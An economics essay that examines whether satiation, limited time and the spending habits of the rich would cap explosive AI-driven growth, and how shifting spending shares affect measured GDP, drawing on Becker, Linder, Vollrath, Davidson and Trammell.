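Without new goods, a person who gets much less value from each extra bit of consumption (an η of 20) would raise consumption by only 3% a year, even if capital returned 62%. For that person's consumption to grow by 30% a year, the range of goods would have to grow by 27% a year, or tenfold in under ten years. With ordinary consumption growth of 2% and a return on capital three points above the discount rate, the range would need to grow by only about 1.85% a year.

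A second measure is the share of spending that would have to go to goods that did not exist a decade earlier. At 30% growth, total spending rises 13.8-fold in ten years, and at 3% it rises by about a third. The share that new goods must take depends on how much more people spend on the old ones, with prices held fixed:

| Spending on existing goods after ten years | Share needed for new goods at 3% growth | Share needed for new goods at 30% growth |
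|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26% | 93% |
| Doubled | none | 85% |
| Five times as high | none | 64% |

The ceiling on British clothing spending was one of the fastest to rise, nearly quadrupling in 27 years, or about 5% a year. If spending on all existing goods grew at that rate, new goods would still have to make up 88% of spending after a decade of 30% growth. No whole economy has ever shifted its spending to new goods that quickly. Demand would depend less on new goods at first, because people with ordinary incomes could start by buying things that only the rich can afford now. Improved versions of old goods would also help.

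Invention on this scale would have to meet wants that people actually have. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues that economic studies of AI focus almost entirely on how much more people could produce, and that few ask what the extra output would be for. She mentions scenarios from the AI company Anthropic in which growth reaches 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year, all derived from AI's effects on jobs. Even the highest is about half the threshold for explosive growth.

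Coyle thinks growth comes from unsolved problems, and that a solved problem soon becomes a small part of the economy. Printing and electricity transformed life, yet printing is now 0.5% of British GDP and electricity generation about 2%. She expects the same of AI, with value shifting toward human relationships. The examples support her claim that AI's own share would shrink, but they don't show that total growth would slow. Output kept growing while printing and electricity became cheap, as people found other things to want over decades or centuries. Coyle also thinks AI could greatly speed up discovery in fields such as health and energy, which would help supply new goods.

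People would still have to learn to want new goods. In *Learning to consume*, Witt asks why consumption has not become satiated despite the unprecedented rise in incomes, and looks for the answer in people's wants, how those wants change, and what people know about consuming. In *Variety, growth and demand*, Saviotti (2001) argues that buyers don't have ready-made preferences for radically new products. They adopt a new product only once they have enough income and skill and it suits them well enough. Even a product better than all earlier ones spreads slowly, because people know little about it.

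Explosive growth would quickly remove the income barrier to buying new goods, but people would still have to learn to use and enjoy them. Suppose households take five years to start buying a new kind of good. At 3% growth, the economy is 16% larger by the time they do. At 30% growth, it is 3.7 times as large, so firms would have to launch products for a market far larger than the one they were selling to. This delay matters most for goods that involve a new activity, and less for a better meal or a more comfortable home, which people can enjoy without learning much.

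## How does limited time cap what a person can consume?

Even a new good that people enjoy at once takes some of their time. In the standard theory, what people buy depends on their preferences, their incomes and prices. Steedman (2001) objects in *Consumption takes time* that the 168 hours in every consumer's week barely appear in this theory. If people can spend only so much on each hour of consumption, their fixed hours could cap what they buy, however many goods firms invent.

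### Activities made from goods and hours

The economist Gary Becker brought time into the theory. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, treats a household as a small factory that combines goods and hours to produce activities. Seeing a play takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's evening. Sleeping takes a bed, a house and the night. Wellbeing depends on the activities, and goods matter only as ingredients. A household faces two limits each day:

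money: p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … = V + wH

time: T₁ + T₂ + … = 24 − H

Here x is the quantity of goods that an activity uses, p is their price, and T is the hours it takes. H is hours of paid work, w is the hourly wage, and V is income from property. Because people can turn an hour into w dollars by working, Becker merges the limits into one:

(p₁x₁ + wT₁) + (p₂x₂ + wT₂) + … = V + 24w

The right side is "full income", the most the household could have if it worked all day and night. On the left, the full cost of each activity includes the wages given up to do it. For someone who earns $30 an hour, a three-hour play with a $60 ticket costs $150, and three hours of television with $1 of goods costs $91. If the wage doubles, the play costs $240 and the television $181. The play goes from costing 65% more than television to costing 33% more, so higher pay pushes people toward activities that use more goods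 per hour. Becker thought this was why Americans seemed careless with goods and careful with time, for example by cooking steaks and chops instead of stews.

The limits on money and time can be merged into one only if people can sell their hours. In a fully automated economy, many people might be unable to earn a wage, and the two limits would then apply separately. Steedman calls this approach a "two-constraint" theory, in which people can have plenty of money and little time, or the reverse. Suppose the most expensive activity anyone enjoys uses $500 of goods an hour. A person awake for 16 hours a day can then spend at most $8,000 a day, or $2.9 million a year, and would leave any further income unspent. New kinds of goods would raise this cap only if they made possible an activity that used more than $500 of goods an hour.

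### What an hour would have to cost

Consumption can be written as hours multiplied by spending per hour. Americans consumed $61,285 each in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures per capita*. At 16 waking hours a day, or 5,840 a year, that was about $10.50 an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) puts time in bed at 9 hours a day for people aged 15 and over, which would raise the figure to about $11.20.

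If consumption per person grew by 30% a year, spending per waking hour would reach about $105 after nine years, $1,050 after less than 18 and $10,500 after 26, at today's prices. People have increased their consumption per hour before. *The Harried Leisure Class* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post, notes that American GDP per person has doubled since the early 1980s with no extra hours in the day. Explosive growth would require another doubling every few years.

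One way to make an hour cost $10,500 is to have many people work for one consumer. A quarter of full-time American employees earn $840 a week or less, which is $21 an hour for a 40-hour week. At that wage, $10,500 would hire 500 people for an hour. A few rich people can live like this, but not everyone can, because each consumer would need 500 workers. For the average person, most of the cost would have to come from machines, materials, energy or design.

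Goods made for a single person, such as films, games or lessons, could use far more than $10,500 worth of resources an hour at today's costs. Suppose a two-hour film costs $50 million to make and 25 million people watch it. That is $1 per viewer per hour, but the same film made for one viewer would cost $25 million an hour. Few people would value a private film anywhere near that much, and someone who pays $15 for the shared version might pay only a little more for their own. If AI made private films cheap enough for everyone, people would spend much less on each one than it costs to make today.

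### Linder's hurried consumers

In *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970), the Swedish economist Staffan Burenstam Linder asked how people would use their free time as they got richer. Living Economics' summary of the book, also titled *The Harried Leisure Class*, starts from the rule that people divide their time so that the last hour of leisure is worth as much as the last hour of work. As growth raises what an hour of work earns, people try to get more out of each hour of leisure too. They buy more expensive versions of goods, use several goods at once, or move quickly from one to the next. They give up activities that goods cannot improve much, such as long courtships and slow home cooking.

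Linder also expected people to replace things instead of repairing them and to think less about each purchase, according to a review of *The Harried Leisure Class* by A Book in Five Minutes that quotes the book at length. He thought "total affluence" was impossible because time becomes scarcer as goods become more plentiful. In his Nobel lecture, Becker likewise argued that more goods may reduce the value of additional goods but make time more valuable, so people's wants can never all be satisfied. His claim is about wellbeing and doesn't establish how much people would buy.

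The Context Institute illustrates Linder's argument with a time budget. Each worker has 16 hours a day, and every hour of work requires half an hour of maintenance and personal care and half an hour of consumption. People then work for eight hours, maintain for four and consume for four. If a machine doubles output per hour of work, and each product takes as much time to maintain and enjoy as before, an hour of work requires two hours of other activities. People can then work for only 5⅓ hours, and output rises by a third. Even if work took no time, people could maintain and consume only twice the original output in 16 hours.

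This cap assumes that each product takes a fixed amount of time. If machines did all the maintenance and personal care, people could consume four times the original output in 16 hours. To consume more than that, they would have to use more goods per hour.

Time-use surveys give mixed support to Linder's claim that people use more goods per hour of leisure as they get richer. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, about 6,100 Americans reported an average of 5.2 hours of leisure the previous day, half of it spent watching television. A household that pays $20 a month for a streaming service and watches it for 2.6 hours a day spends about 25 cents an hour. Between 2015 and 2025, time spent on games and leisure computer use rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day, while socializing fell from 41 to 35 minutes. If free or very cheap digital entertainment keeps improving, people could enjoy their leisure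 more while spending less, which would make it harder for demand to keep up with output.

Averages are a weak test of Linder's argument, however, because people with no wage to lose have less reason to economize on time. People aged 75 and over had 7.4 hours of leisure a day, while those aged 35 to 44 had 3.9. A better test would compare spending per hour of leisure among people with different wages, but this survey does not record spending. Feeling rushed is not good evidence either, because it has several possible causes. *Busyness as the badge of honour for the new superordinate working class* lists more intense leisure, a growing gap in working hours between groups, and a change in what being busy means.

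### Can more goods make up for a lack of time?

How much people gain from using more goods per hour depends on the elasticity of substitution between goods and time. This is the percentage by which people raise the ratio of goods to hours in an activity when time becomes 1% more expensive relative to goods. Becker cites a study of recreation by the economist John Owen, which found that people do replace time with goods but that the elasticity appears to be below 1. If it is one-half, a simple formula for an activity is

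Z = 2xT / (x + T)

where Z is the amount of the activity, x is goods and T is hours. With one hour and one unit of goods, Z is 1. Ten units of goods raise it to 1.82 and a thousand units to 1.998, but no amount of goods can raise it above 2.

People might still keep buying more as they approach this ceiling. If the elasticity of substitution between goods and time is one-half, doubling a person's goods near the ceiling reduces the value of one more unit by about three-quarters, so η, the rate at which marginal utility falls, is about 2. Consumption could then grow by 30% a year if capital returned 62%. People would gain very little from each increase, but they would keep consuming more because the high return on capital made further goods so cheap. For any constant elasticity below 1, η approaches 1 divided by that elasticity, so η would reach 20, which would reduce consumption growth to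 3% a year, only if the elasticity were as low as 0.05.

A different formula leads to the opposite conclusion. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research organization, Trammell writes the value of time spent with machine-made goods as

N × (1 − e^−K)

where K is the quantity of goods and N is their quality. Five units of goods already give more than 99% of the possible value. Here η is equal to K, so consumption growth falls toward zero unless N improves. Both formulas put a ceiling on the value of an hour, and the difference is how quickly people approach it. Owen's study of recreation before 1964 cannot settle this for people who consume a thousand times as much.

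### Finding more hours

People could consume more at the same spending per hour if they had more time to do it. Americans spend 6.4 hours a day on leisure and meals, and another 6.0 on paid work, housework and shopping. AI agents that shopped for people would free at most 0.7 of those 6.0 hours. The table shows how much some extreme changes would increase the time for leisure and meals, and how many years of 30% growth the extra time would support.

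| Change | Hours multiplied by | Years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do all paid work, housework and shopping | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| People no longer need sleep | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| People do three things at once, all the time | 3 | 4.2 |
| The population doubles | 2 | 2.6 |
| All four | 20 | 11 |

Each of these gains can happen only once. Together they would support about 11 years of explosive growth. But for output to rise a thousandfold, people would still have to spend 50 times as much per hour of activity.

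Some of the changes are also unlikely. Americans have chosen more sleep as they have become richer, and spent 28 more minutes a day sleeping or trying to sleep in 2024 than in 2003, according to *Americans are sleeping (a little) more than they used to*. Doing several things at once is more realistic. Marginal Revolution gives the examples of eating while watching and exercising while listening. The Bureau of Labor Statistics records only people's main activity, except when they are also looking after children. Adults living with a child under 13 look after a child for 5.1 hours a day while doing something else, including 1.9 hours of leisure. However, attention is limited, and watching two films at once probably isn't twice as enjoyable as watching one.

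Longer lives would increase the number of people alive at any time, and so total hours, but not the hours each person has in a year. A larger population delays the limit only briefly. In *Comments from reviewer*, another economist who reviewed Davidson's report argues that people with finite lives can consume only finite amounts, even if output is infinite. Taking a very high level of consumption as the limit, the reviewer estimates that the world would reach it after about 46 years of 30% growth with today's population, and after about 56 years with 100 billion people.

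### Spending that takes almost no time

Some purchases benefit people while taking little of their time. Insurance protects a family that never thinks about it. A vaccination takes minutes and can protect someone for years. A house provides safety and storage while its owners are away, and shelter while they sleep. Someone can enjoy owning a painting without looking at it often. The figure of $10.50 an hour already includes rent, medical bills and insurance premiums, so people spend much less than that on what they are doing in a typical hour. If spending on items like these kept rising with income, fixed hours would not cap total consumption.

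These purchases have limits of their own. A larger house is worth less to someone who already has plenty of space, and no amount of insurance is worth more than removing the risk altogether. Possessions can also take time to maintain. Living Economics gives the example of swimming-pool owners who spend so long cleaning the pool that they have little time to swim. Robots could do the cleaning, but Trammell notes that extra consumption also uses up appetite, tolerance for alcohol, physical stamina and room around the house.

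He also suggests that people could spend heavily on relaxing these limits, for example on treatments that reduce the need for sleep or increase stamina. More speculatively, people might pay to change their brains so that they experience more wellbeing in the same amount of time. Fixed hours would then no longer cap the value of consumption, but no such treatment exists.

### Taking growth as leisure

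People can also use higher productivity to work less. Full-time American workers still work 8.5 hours on an average weekday, so the fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted has not arrived. In *The dynamics of willingness*, Ropke (1999) asks why people in rich countries have taken most of their productivity gains as income instead of leisure.

In Becker's model, a higher wage has two opposing effects. People can afford more activities, which take time, so they want to work less. But each hour away from work also costs them more in lost wages, which gives them a reason to work more. Higher income from property has only the first effect, so it normally reduces working hours. Becker thought that hours had fallen over the long run mainly because time-consuming activities were luxuries. If AI raised people's income mainly through the capital they own, they would probably cut their hours more than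 they have in response to rising wages, which would make Vollrath's example of a worker who retires at 35 more plausible.

How much a cut in working hours reduces output depends on how much of the work people still do. In a competitive economy, output falls by roughly the percentage cut in hours multiplied by labour's share of income. If that share is 60%, a 10% cut in hours reduces output by about 6%. If machines do nearly everything and the share is 5%, the same cut reduces output by 0.5%, and in a fully automated economy it has no effect. Output could still stop growing if people chose to save less and so own fewer machines.

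In an economy run by machines, shorter working hours could increase demand by giving people more time to consume. Americans aged 65 to 74 work 3.7 fewer hours a day than those aged 35 to 44 and have 3.0 more hours of leisure. The two groups also differ in health and family duties, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what working-age people would do if they stopped working. The extra demand could be small if they spent most of the added time watching television.

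## How far is the world from the consumption of today's richest people?

Limits on wants and time would stop growth only when people came close to the most they could use. The very rich are closest to that point, so the economists who discussed Davidson's report used billionaires to guess how much people could use and how long the world would take to reach that level.

### A ceiling of $4 billion a year

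The reviewer who estimated that 30% growth could bring everyone to the limit of human consumption in about 46 years was Paul Gaggl, whom Davidson lists among the reviewers of the final version. Gaggl began with average output per head in 2017, which he put at $23,038. He took the figure from the Penn World Table, a database that allows for differences in prices between countries. For the ceiling he used $4 billion a year, roughly the amount by which Bill Gates's wealth grew between 2017 and 2018. The time to get from one to the other is

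years = ln(ceiling / starting level) / ln(1 + growth rate)

The ceiling is about 174,000 times the starting level, so reaching it at 30% annual growth would take ln(174,000) / ln(1.3) = 12.06 / 0.262, or 46 years. At 2% growth it would take about 610 years, and longer if the population also grew, which is why Gaggl gave a range of 600 to 800. He concluded that the ceiling hardly matters at today's growth rates but could matter soon at 30%, though he still found a few decades of explosive growth conceivable.

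The trouble is that $4 billion was not what Gates spent. A rise in someone's wealth is what is left of their income, including gains on their shares, after they have paid for everything they consumed or gave away. Gaggl's figure therefore measures money that Gates did not use, and a ceiling on consumption is probably far lower. The formula makes it easy to try other ceilings:

| Ceiling per person per year | Multiple of the starting level | Years at 30% growth | Years at 2% growth |
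|---|---|---|---|
| Average US income, at six times the world average | 6 | 7 | 90 |
| $1 million | 43 | 14 | 190 |
| $50 million | 2,170 | 29 | 388 |
| $4 billion | 174,000 | 46 | 609 |

Cutting the ceiling by a factor of 80, from $4 billion to $50 million, means the world would reach it only 17 years sooner. The starting level matters just as little. If world output per head were half of Gaggl's figure, the world would reach every ceiling given in dollars 2.6 years later. The table treats all output as consumption. If half of output went to investment, people would reach each level of consumption another 2.6 years later.

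### Catching up with rich countries

The first row comes from Davidson's reply to Vollrath, which put average world income at about a sixth of the American average. Bringing everyone up to the American level would therefore multiply world output by six. That ratio fits a comparison at market exchange rates. Gaggl's world average of $23,000 allows for lower prices in poor countries, which makes the gap smaller. The United States produced about $60,000 per head in 2017, or 2.6 times as much. At 30% growth, the world would reach that level in less than four years.

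A newer estimate is slightly higher. According to Fortune's (2026) account of a McKinsey book, world GDP would have to be about eight times today's for everyone to live as the Swiss do. That would take two to three times today's energy use and around 30 times as much clean electricity. In the book's scenario, productivity growth rises to only about 2.7% a year. At 30% annual growth, output would rise eightfold in eight years.

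Vollrath agreed that the effects of satiation might be small while billions of people have yet to acquire the durable goods of rich countries. He added that at 30% growth everyone would soon be rich enough to feel them, though that might still be 100 years away. The 30% growth and the 100 years are hard to reconcile, because a sixfold rise over 100 years is growth of 1.8% a year, slower than the world economy grows now.

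The catch-up also requires the extra income to reach the poor. If the richest tenth of people had half of world income and received all the growth, a sixfold rise in world income would raise theirs elevenfold and leave everyone else's unchanged. The poor would still want refrigerators but would have no extra money to buy them.

### What Jeff Bezos buys

Davidson's second reply was that some people already have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the American average. If the world caught up with them, output would rise 60-fold to 6,000-fold, which would take 16 to 33 years at 30% annual growth.

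Vollrath did not think the comparison helped. He reckoned that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had about 60,000 times his own wealth but certainly not 60,000 times as many refrigerators or cars. Most of Bezos's income goes into investments. What he does spend, Vollrath guessed, goes on things that take a great deal of work to make, such as a suit of yarn hand-spun by Peruvian villagers. Davidson asked whether real consumption would then rise by less than the money figures suggest if everyone bought the same basket. Vollrath answered with an example:

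- Today, 99 people consume one unit of goods each, and each unit takes one unit of inputs. Bezos consumes 10,000 units, which take two inputs each. The economy makes 10,099 units from 20,099 inputs.
- If all 100 people consumed as Bezos does, the economy would make 1,000,000 units from 2,000,000 inputs.

Output per unit of input falls slightly, from 0.502 to 0.5, while consumption rises 99-fold. The example shows that the economy would need about 100 times as many inputs, but not that people would stop wanting more. Vollrath granted that consumption would be far higher.

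Whether everyone could consume like today's richest people depends on what that consumption requires. A fully automated economy could build the extra machines, but if buyers want other people's time, the supply is limited. As Vollrath put it, "You can't have a bespoke suit that is mass-produced." The best beachfront land is also limited.

This lowers the ceiling, but may not mean reaching it much sooner. Suppose nine-tenths of a $50 million basket consists of human service, famous paintings and other things that machines cannot make more of. The remaining $5 million is still 217 times average world output per person, which would take about 20 years to reach at 30% growth a year. Vollrath's objection is decisive only if almost nothing that the rich enjoy can be produced in quantity, or if people come to value human work so much that they lose interest in everything else.

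### How much the rich save

Vollrath's claim that the very rich mostly save rests on better evidence. Their saving is hard to measure, though, because people save a larger share of their income in unusually good years, so high earners seem thriftier than they are over a lifetime.

Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More*, estimated how saving varies with lasting income, using three American surveys, mostly from the 1980s, and several stand-ins for that income. In the Survey of Consumer Finances, they measured saving as the change in a household's wealth between 1983 and 1989, divided by its income over those six years. Among households headed by people in their forties, the median saving rate was 1% in the bottom fifth by income, 24% in the top fifth, 37% in the top 5% and 51% in the top 1%. The top 1% saved 36% when they ranked households by the income predicted from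 the value of their cars, and 46% when they used income from six years earlier.

The numbers for the top 1% are imprecise because only 86 of the 728 working-age households were in that group. They also include rises in the value of assets. In another of the surveys, leaving out such gains cut the saving rate of the top fifth from 19% to 14%, compared with 1% for the bottom fifth. So the rich set aside a larger share of their income, in addition to gaining from rising asset prices.

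*Do the Rich Really Save More*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, uses the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances to compare households' wealth with their total lifetime earnings. The ratio is consistently higher only in the top 10 or 20 percent of earners, and only in the top 10 percent when capital gains are excluded. The paper describes earlier results as mixed.

For the demand objection, the most useful number is how fast spending rises with lasting income, the part of earnings that stays with a person for life. Straub (2019), in *Consumption, Savings, and the Distribution of Permanent Income*, estimated it from an American survey that has followed the same households' income and total spending since 1999. Straub isolated lasting income using information from other years, such as what people earned when they first entered the labour market. A household with 1% more lasting income spends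 about 0.7% more. A straight line fits the data well when both are in logarithms, so the survey shows no sign of spending levelling off.

An elasticity of 0.7 makes Davidson's multiples much smaller. Someone with 10 times the average income would consume 5 times as much as the average person, and someone with 1,000 times the income would consume 126 times as much. World consumption would then have to rise between 30-fold and 760-fold to match today's rich, which takes 13 to 25 years at 30% growth instead of 16 to 33. The same elasticity gives a rough replacement for Gaggl's ceiling. A person receiving $4 billion a year has about 50,000 times the average American income and would consume about $120 million. At 30% growth, average world consumption would reach that level in 33 years.

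That calculation extrapolates the estimate far beyond the households it came from. The Survey of Consumer Finances covers the rich better than most surveys, but it deliberately leaves out the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans. Information about billionaires' spending therefore comes mostly from news reports about things like yachts and weddings.

Saving by the richest is also large relative to the whole economy. *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) estimates it in two ways, by subtracting consumption and taxes from income and by tracking changes in wealth excluding price rises. Yearly saving by the top 1% rose by about 3% of national income from the 1960s and 1970s to the years after 2000. Since 2000 it has, on average, exceeded the country's net investment. Their later work, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, found that the top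 tenth of earners save 10 to 20 percentage points more of their income than other people born at the same time.

None of this shows that the rich have run out of things to buy. Straub suggests that they are saving for later expenses, such as college fees, medical treatment and charity, or for their heirs. But in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much*, the economist Christopher Carroll argues that neither the future consumption of the richest households nor that of their heirs can explain their saving. The simplest account is that they value wealth for itself, or for the power and status it brings. This is the best support for Vollrath, because it implies that the very richest value spending another dollar on consumption less than saving it. It also gives people a reason to keep accumulating capital, whatever that capital is used for.

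The saving habits of rich people may also be a poor guide to how much rich societies would save. Dynan and colleagues note that the American saving rate did not rise over the twentieth century, even though incomes grew enormously. An American on an average income today would have been rich in 1900, but does not save as the rich did then. If the saving of the rich depended on how much they had rather than how much more they had than others, the national rate should have risen. The record is less clear for recent decades, when saving by different groups moved in opposite directions. According to Equitable Growth, the bottom 90% of American families by wealth saved 7% of their income in 1979 and minus 7% in 2007. Over the longer period, though, average spending has kept up with average income, which suggests that if everyone had a millionaire's income, they would spend more of it than today's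 millionaires do.

### When the limit would bind

How low the ceiling must be to prevent explosive growth depends on how long that growth would last. Davidson put the probability of growth above 30% a year, beginning before 2100 and lasting more than ten years, at about 30%, but warned that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. Ten years at 30% would take Gaggl's $23,000 to about $320,000 per person. A ceiling below that would rule out Davidson's scenario, while a ceiling of $1 million would allow about four more years of growth at the same rate.

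This assumes that growth jumps to 30% at once. In the growth models Davidson studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30% even after AI could replace workers, though he expected it to happen faster. If growth climbed evenly from 3% to 30% over 20 years, output would already be about 20 times higher, or $470,000 a head, by the time growth reached 30%. A ceiling of $1 million would then allow less than three years of growth at that rate, and one of $50 million about 18.

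The demand objection is stronger if AI speeds up the economy gradually. A spending ceiling of around $1 million a year would then nearly be enough for it to succeed. But a ceiling that low is hard to reconcile with how households spend. In Straub's data, spending keeps rising with lasting income up to the highest incomes the survey covers. Today's rich also spend much more than $1 million a year, even though almost nobody designs goods for people with that much money.

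## What does satiation do to measured GDP?

Estimates of how soon everyone could live like a billionaire treat world output as one quantity growing at one rate. Statisticians construct that quantity from millions of goods whose output grows at different rates. Satiation affects each good's weight in the total, so it can slow measured growth even while output of every good keeps rising.

### How statisticians measure real growth

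Real growth is growth in the amounts people buy, leaving out general changes in prices. Statisticians take the growth in the quantity of each good and weight it by the good's share of total spending:

real growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

where s is a good's spending share and g is the growth rate of its quantity. If food takes 20% of spending, a 1% rise in the quantity of food adds 0.2% to real growth.

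When prices change quickly, measured GDP growth depends heavily on which year's prices set the weights. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, imagines an economy that makes three units of apples and three of brass, all at $1 a unit. A year later, a new technique has cut the price of brass to 10 cents and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples are unchanged. At the old prices, output rises from $6 to $18, or 200%. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, or 36%. American statisticians take the geometric mean of the two growth factors, here 3 and 1.36, which gives growth of about 102%.

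They repeat this for each pair of neighbouring periods and link the results, a method called chain-weighting. Most developed countries now revise their weights every year, according to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. The economic historian Angus Maddison thought that doing the same for the years before 1950 would require a major reinterpretation of American growth.

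Under chain-weighting, a good that suddenly becomes cheap can raise growth for a few years, but later its price is so low that it hardly affects measured growth. Wentworth concludes that over long periods real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least.

### Two goods growing at different speeds

Suppose people spend half their money on good A, whose output grows by 50% a year, and half on good B, whose output grows by 10%. Measured growth is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%, just high enough to count as explosive.

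After a year, the quantity of A has risen by 36% relative to B. Suppose people have little use for the extra A, so its relative price falls by 2% for every 1% rise in its relative quantity. The price of A then falls by 46% relative to B, and spending on A falls by 27% relative to B. A's share of spending drops from 50% to 42%, which lowers measured growth to 27%, although both goods are growing as fast as before.

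The table continues the calculation for 20 years and adds two cases in which people have more use for the extra A.

| Fall in A's relative price for each 1% rise in its relative quantity | Growth now | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (A and B are complements) | 30% | 17% | 12% | 10% |
| 1% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5% (A and B are substitutes) | 30% | 37% | 43% | 48% |

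Vollrath was referring to the complements when he told Davidson that explosive growth might "eat itself". He added that the faster A improves, the sooner growth slows. If A grew by 100% a year, measured growth would start at 55% but fall to 14% after five years, lower than if A grew by only 50% a year.

The argument holds only if people treat the goods as complements, which the evidence supports for broad sectors. The estimate by Comin and colleagues implies that a good's relative price falls by about 1.75% for each 1% rise in its relative quantity. The argument also requires that some good keeps growing slowly. If B grew by 30% a year, measured growth could never fall below 30%.

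Even when both conditions hold, growth may be explosive for a while. If A starts with 95% of spending instead of half, measured growth begins at 48% and stays above 30% for more than nine years, during which output rises about 25-fold. Davidson similarly argues that until services only humans can provide take a large share of spending, rapid growth in everything else can still drive up GDP. Farming is a precedent for what happens later. It once made up so much of the economy that total growth depended closely on farm productivity, but its share is now so small that further productivity gains barely affect total growth.

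### When the measure is consistent

In the two-good example, measured growth slows but higher output still means people are better off, because the calculation assumes that rich and poor divide their spending in the same way. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows how much depends on this assumption.

People have homothetic preferences if, whenever they prefer one basket of goods to another, they would still prefer it after both baskets grew by the same factor. If everyone also has the same preferences, people at every income spend the same fraction of their budget on each good. Real consumption then grows at the same rate as an index that ranks baskets by how much people want them. More is always better, and the order in which goods become plentiful doesn't affect how much real consumption grows in total.

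Engel's law shows that actual preferences are different, since poorer families spend a larger share on food. The order can then change the result. In a simple case of the formula Trammell uses, c units of a good give a person wellbeing of

u(c) = c / (1 + c)

Suppose one unit of any good gives half the wellbeing that the good can ever provide, and nine units give 90%. People start with one unit of food and one of string quartet performances, and end up with ten units of food and two of quartets. Chain-weighted consumption rises 4.3-fold if food expands first but 3.8-fold if quartets do, even though people end up with the same goods. The difference arises because people spend a larger share on quartets when food is plentiful, so growth in quartets gets more weight after food has expanded.

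Trammell separates this problem from GDP's more familiar omissions, such as free software, home cooking and better weather. Statisticians could in principle correct those omissions, for example by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a free app. Such corrections would give a complete measure of prosperity if everyone had the same homothetic preferences. Otherwise, there is no single quantity for better statistics to measure.

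### Food and string quartets

In Trammell's main example, the economy at first produces only food. Food output grows by 5% a year, so real GDP does too. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances eventually grows by 1% a year. Food output still grows by 5%, and people gain a new pleasure.

Suppose people have nine units of food and one of quartets. By the formula above, food gives them wellbeing of 0.9 and quartets add 0.5. When people choose freely, prices are proportional to the value of one more unit, so spending on each good is proportional to c / (1 + c)². That is 0.09 for food and 0.25 for quartets, so food takes 26% of spending and measured growth is about 2.1%. Fifty years later, food takes 4% of spending and growth is below 1.2%. Real GDP roughly doubles over those fifty years. Without quartets it would have risen more than elevenfold, but people would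 have been worse off.

If musicians then stopped playing, GDP would fall further. People would have only the same food as in a world that never had quartets, but their measured GDP would be much lower.

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) derives the same result from an economy that divides its workers between the two goods. Spending shifts to the slow-growing good, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. People usually cite the effect to explain why AI would disappoint if it could not do every job. Trammell's version applies even if machines can do every job, because a new good can slow measured growth even if robots make it.

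The result depends on new goods growing more slowly than old ones. Trammell offers two reasons why they might. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more goods, so each improves more slowly. If producers learn mainly by producing, they may also expand output of a new good slowly while it is expensive and they make little of it. But Trammell points out that output of semiconductors, a recent invention, grows faster than output of musical performances. Fast-growing new goods like semiconductors could raise measured growth, and the theory does not show whether these or slow-growing new goods will be more common.

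The problem is easy to miss because GDP tracks prosperity well in the comparisons people usually make. Countries with a higher GDP can afford more of the goods that exist at the time. Over the long run, GDP and living standards have risen together because new goods have arrived while output of the old ones has grown. Neither fact shows that a future with faster GDP growth would be better than one with slower growth.

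### Every good becomes free, and growth stays the same

Another of Trammell's models has an endless sequence of goods. Each becomes easier to produce at an accelerating rate until, at a set time, it is free in unlimited quantities. People can get at most one unit of wellbeing from each good, so once a good is free they spend their money on later goods in the sequence.

If a good will become free in i units of time, people buy −ln(i) units of it, or none if i is greater than 1. The table shows four goods with different values of i.

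| Time until the good is free | Quantity bought | Growth rate of quantity | Weight in spending (average good = 1) | Growth × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1,055% | 0.38 | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 289% | 1.39 | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 434% | 0.92 | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2,171% | 0.18 | 400% |

A good's quantity grows fastest when people have just begun to buy it and again when it is almost free. At both points it makes up a small share of their spending. The fast growth and the small share cancel exactly, so measured growth stays at 400% per unit of time forever. The model does not fix the length of that unit. If it is a century, the economy grows by about 4% a year.

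Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. In the cotton, steel and car industries that Bessen studied, demand rose quickly and then levelled off, which fits the idea in one respect.

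The exact cancellation comes from the formulas Trammell chose, but the model shows how the same technical progress can produce very different GDP figures. If the line contained only one good, people would spend everything on it, and measured growth would rise without limit as it became free. With an endless line of new goods, growth is constant. If people moved their spending to goods that improved more slowly, growth would fall. The first good becomes free at the same moment in all three cases.

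### Trammell's odds

For a fully automated economy, Trammell starts from the A-times-K formula, in which growth depends on how fast robots can build more robots. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason why machines could not eventually do better. His central case is therefore a growth rate one million to ten million times today's. He is very unsure how this would appear in GDP, because nobody knows how people a thousand times richer would divide their spending. His middle 50% range for the peak growth rate is 10 to a trillion times today's rate.

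He also gives about a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply permanently limits measured growth before it exceeds ten times today's rate. His candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts, fast transport routes, parts of government and human contact. His median then follows from simple arithmetic:

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

The quarter is the probability he gives to measured growth peaking at no more than ten times today's rate even without such a limit. His median peak is therefore about ten times today's rate, so he thinks measured growth is about as likely as not to ever pass the threshold for explosive growth.

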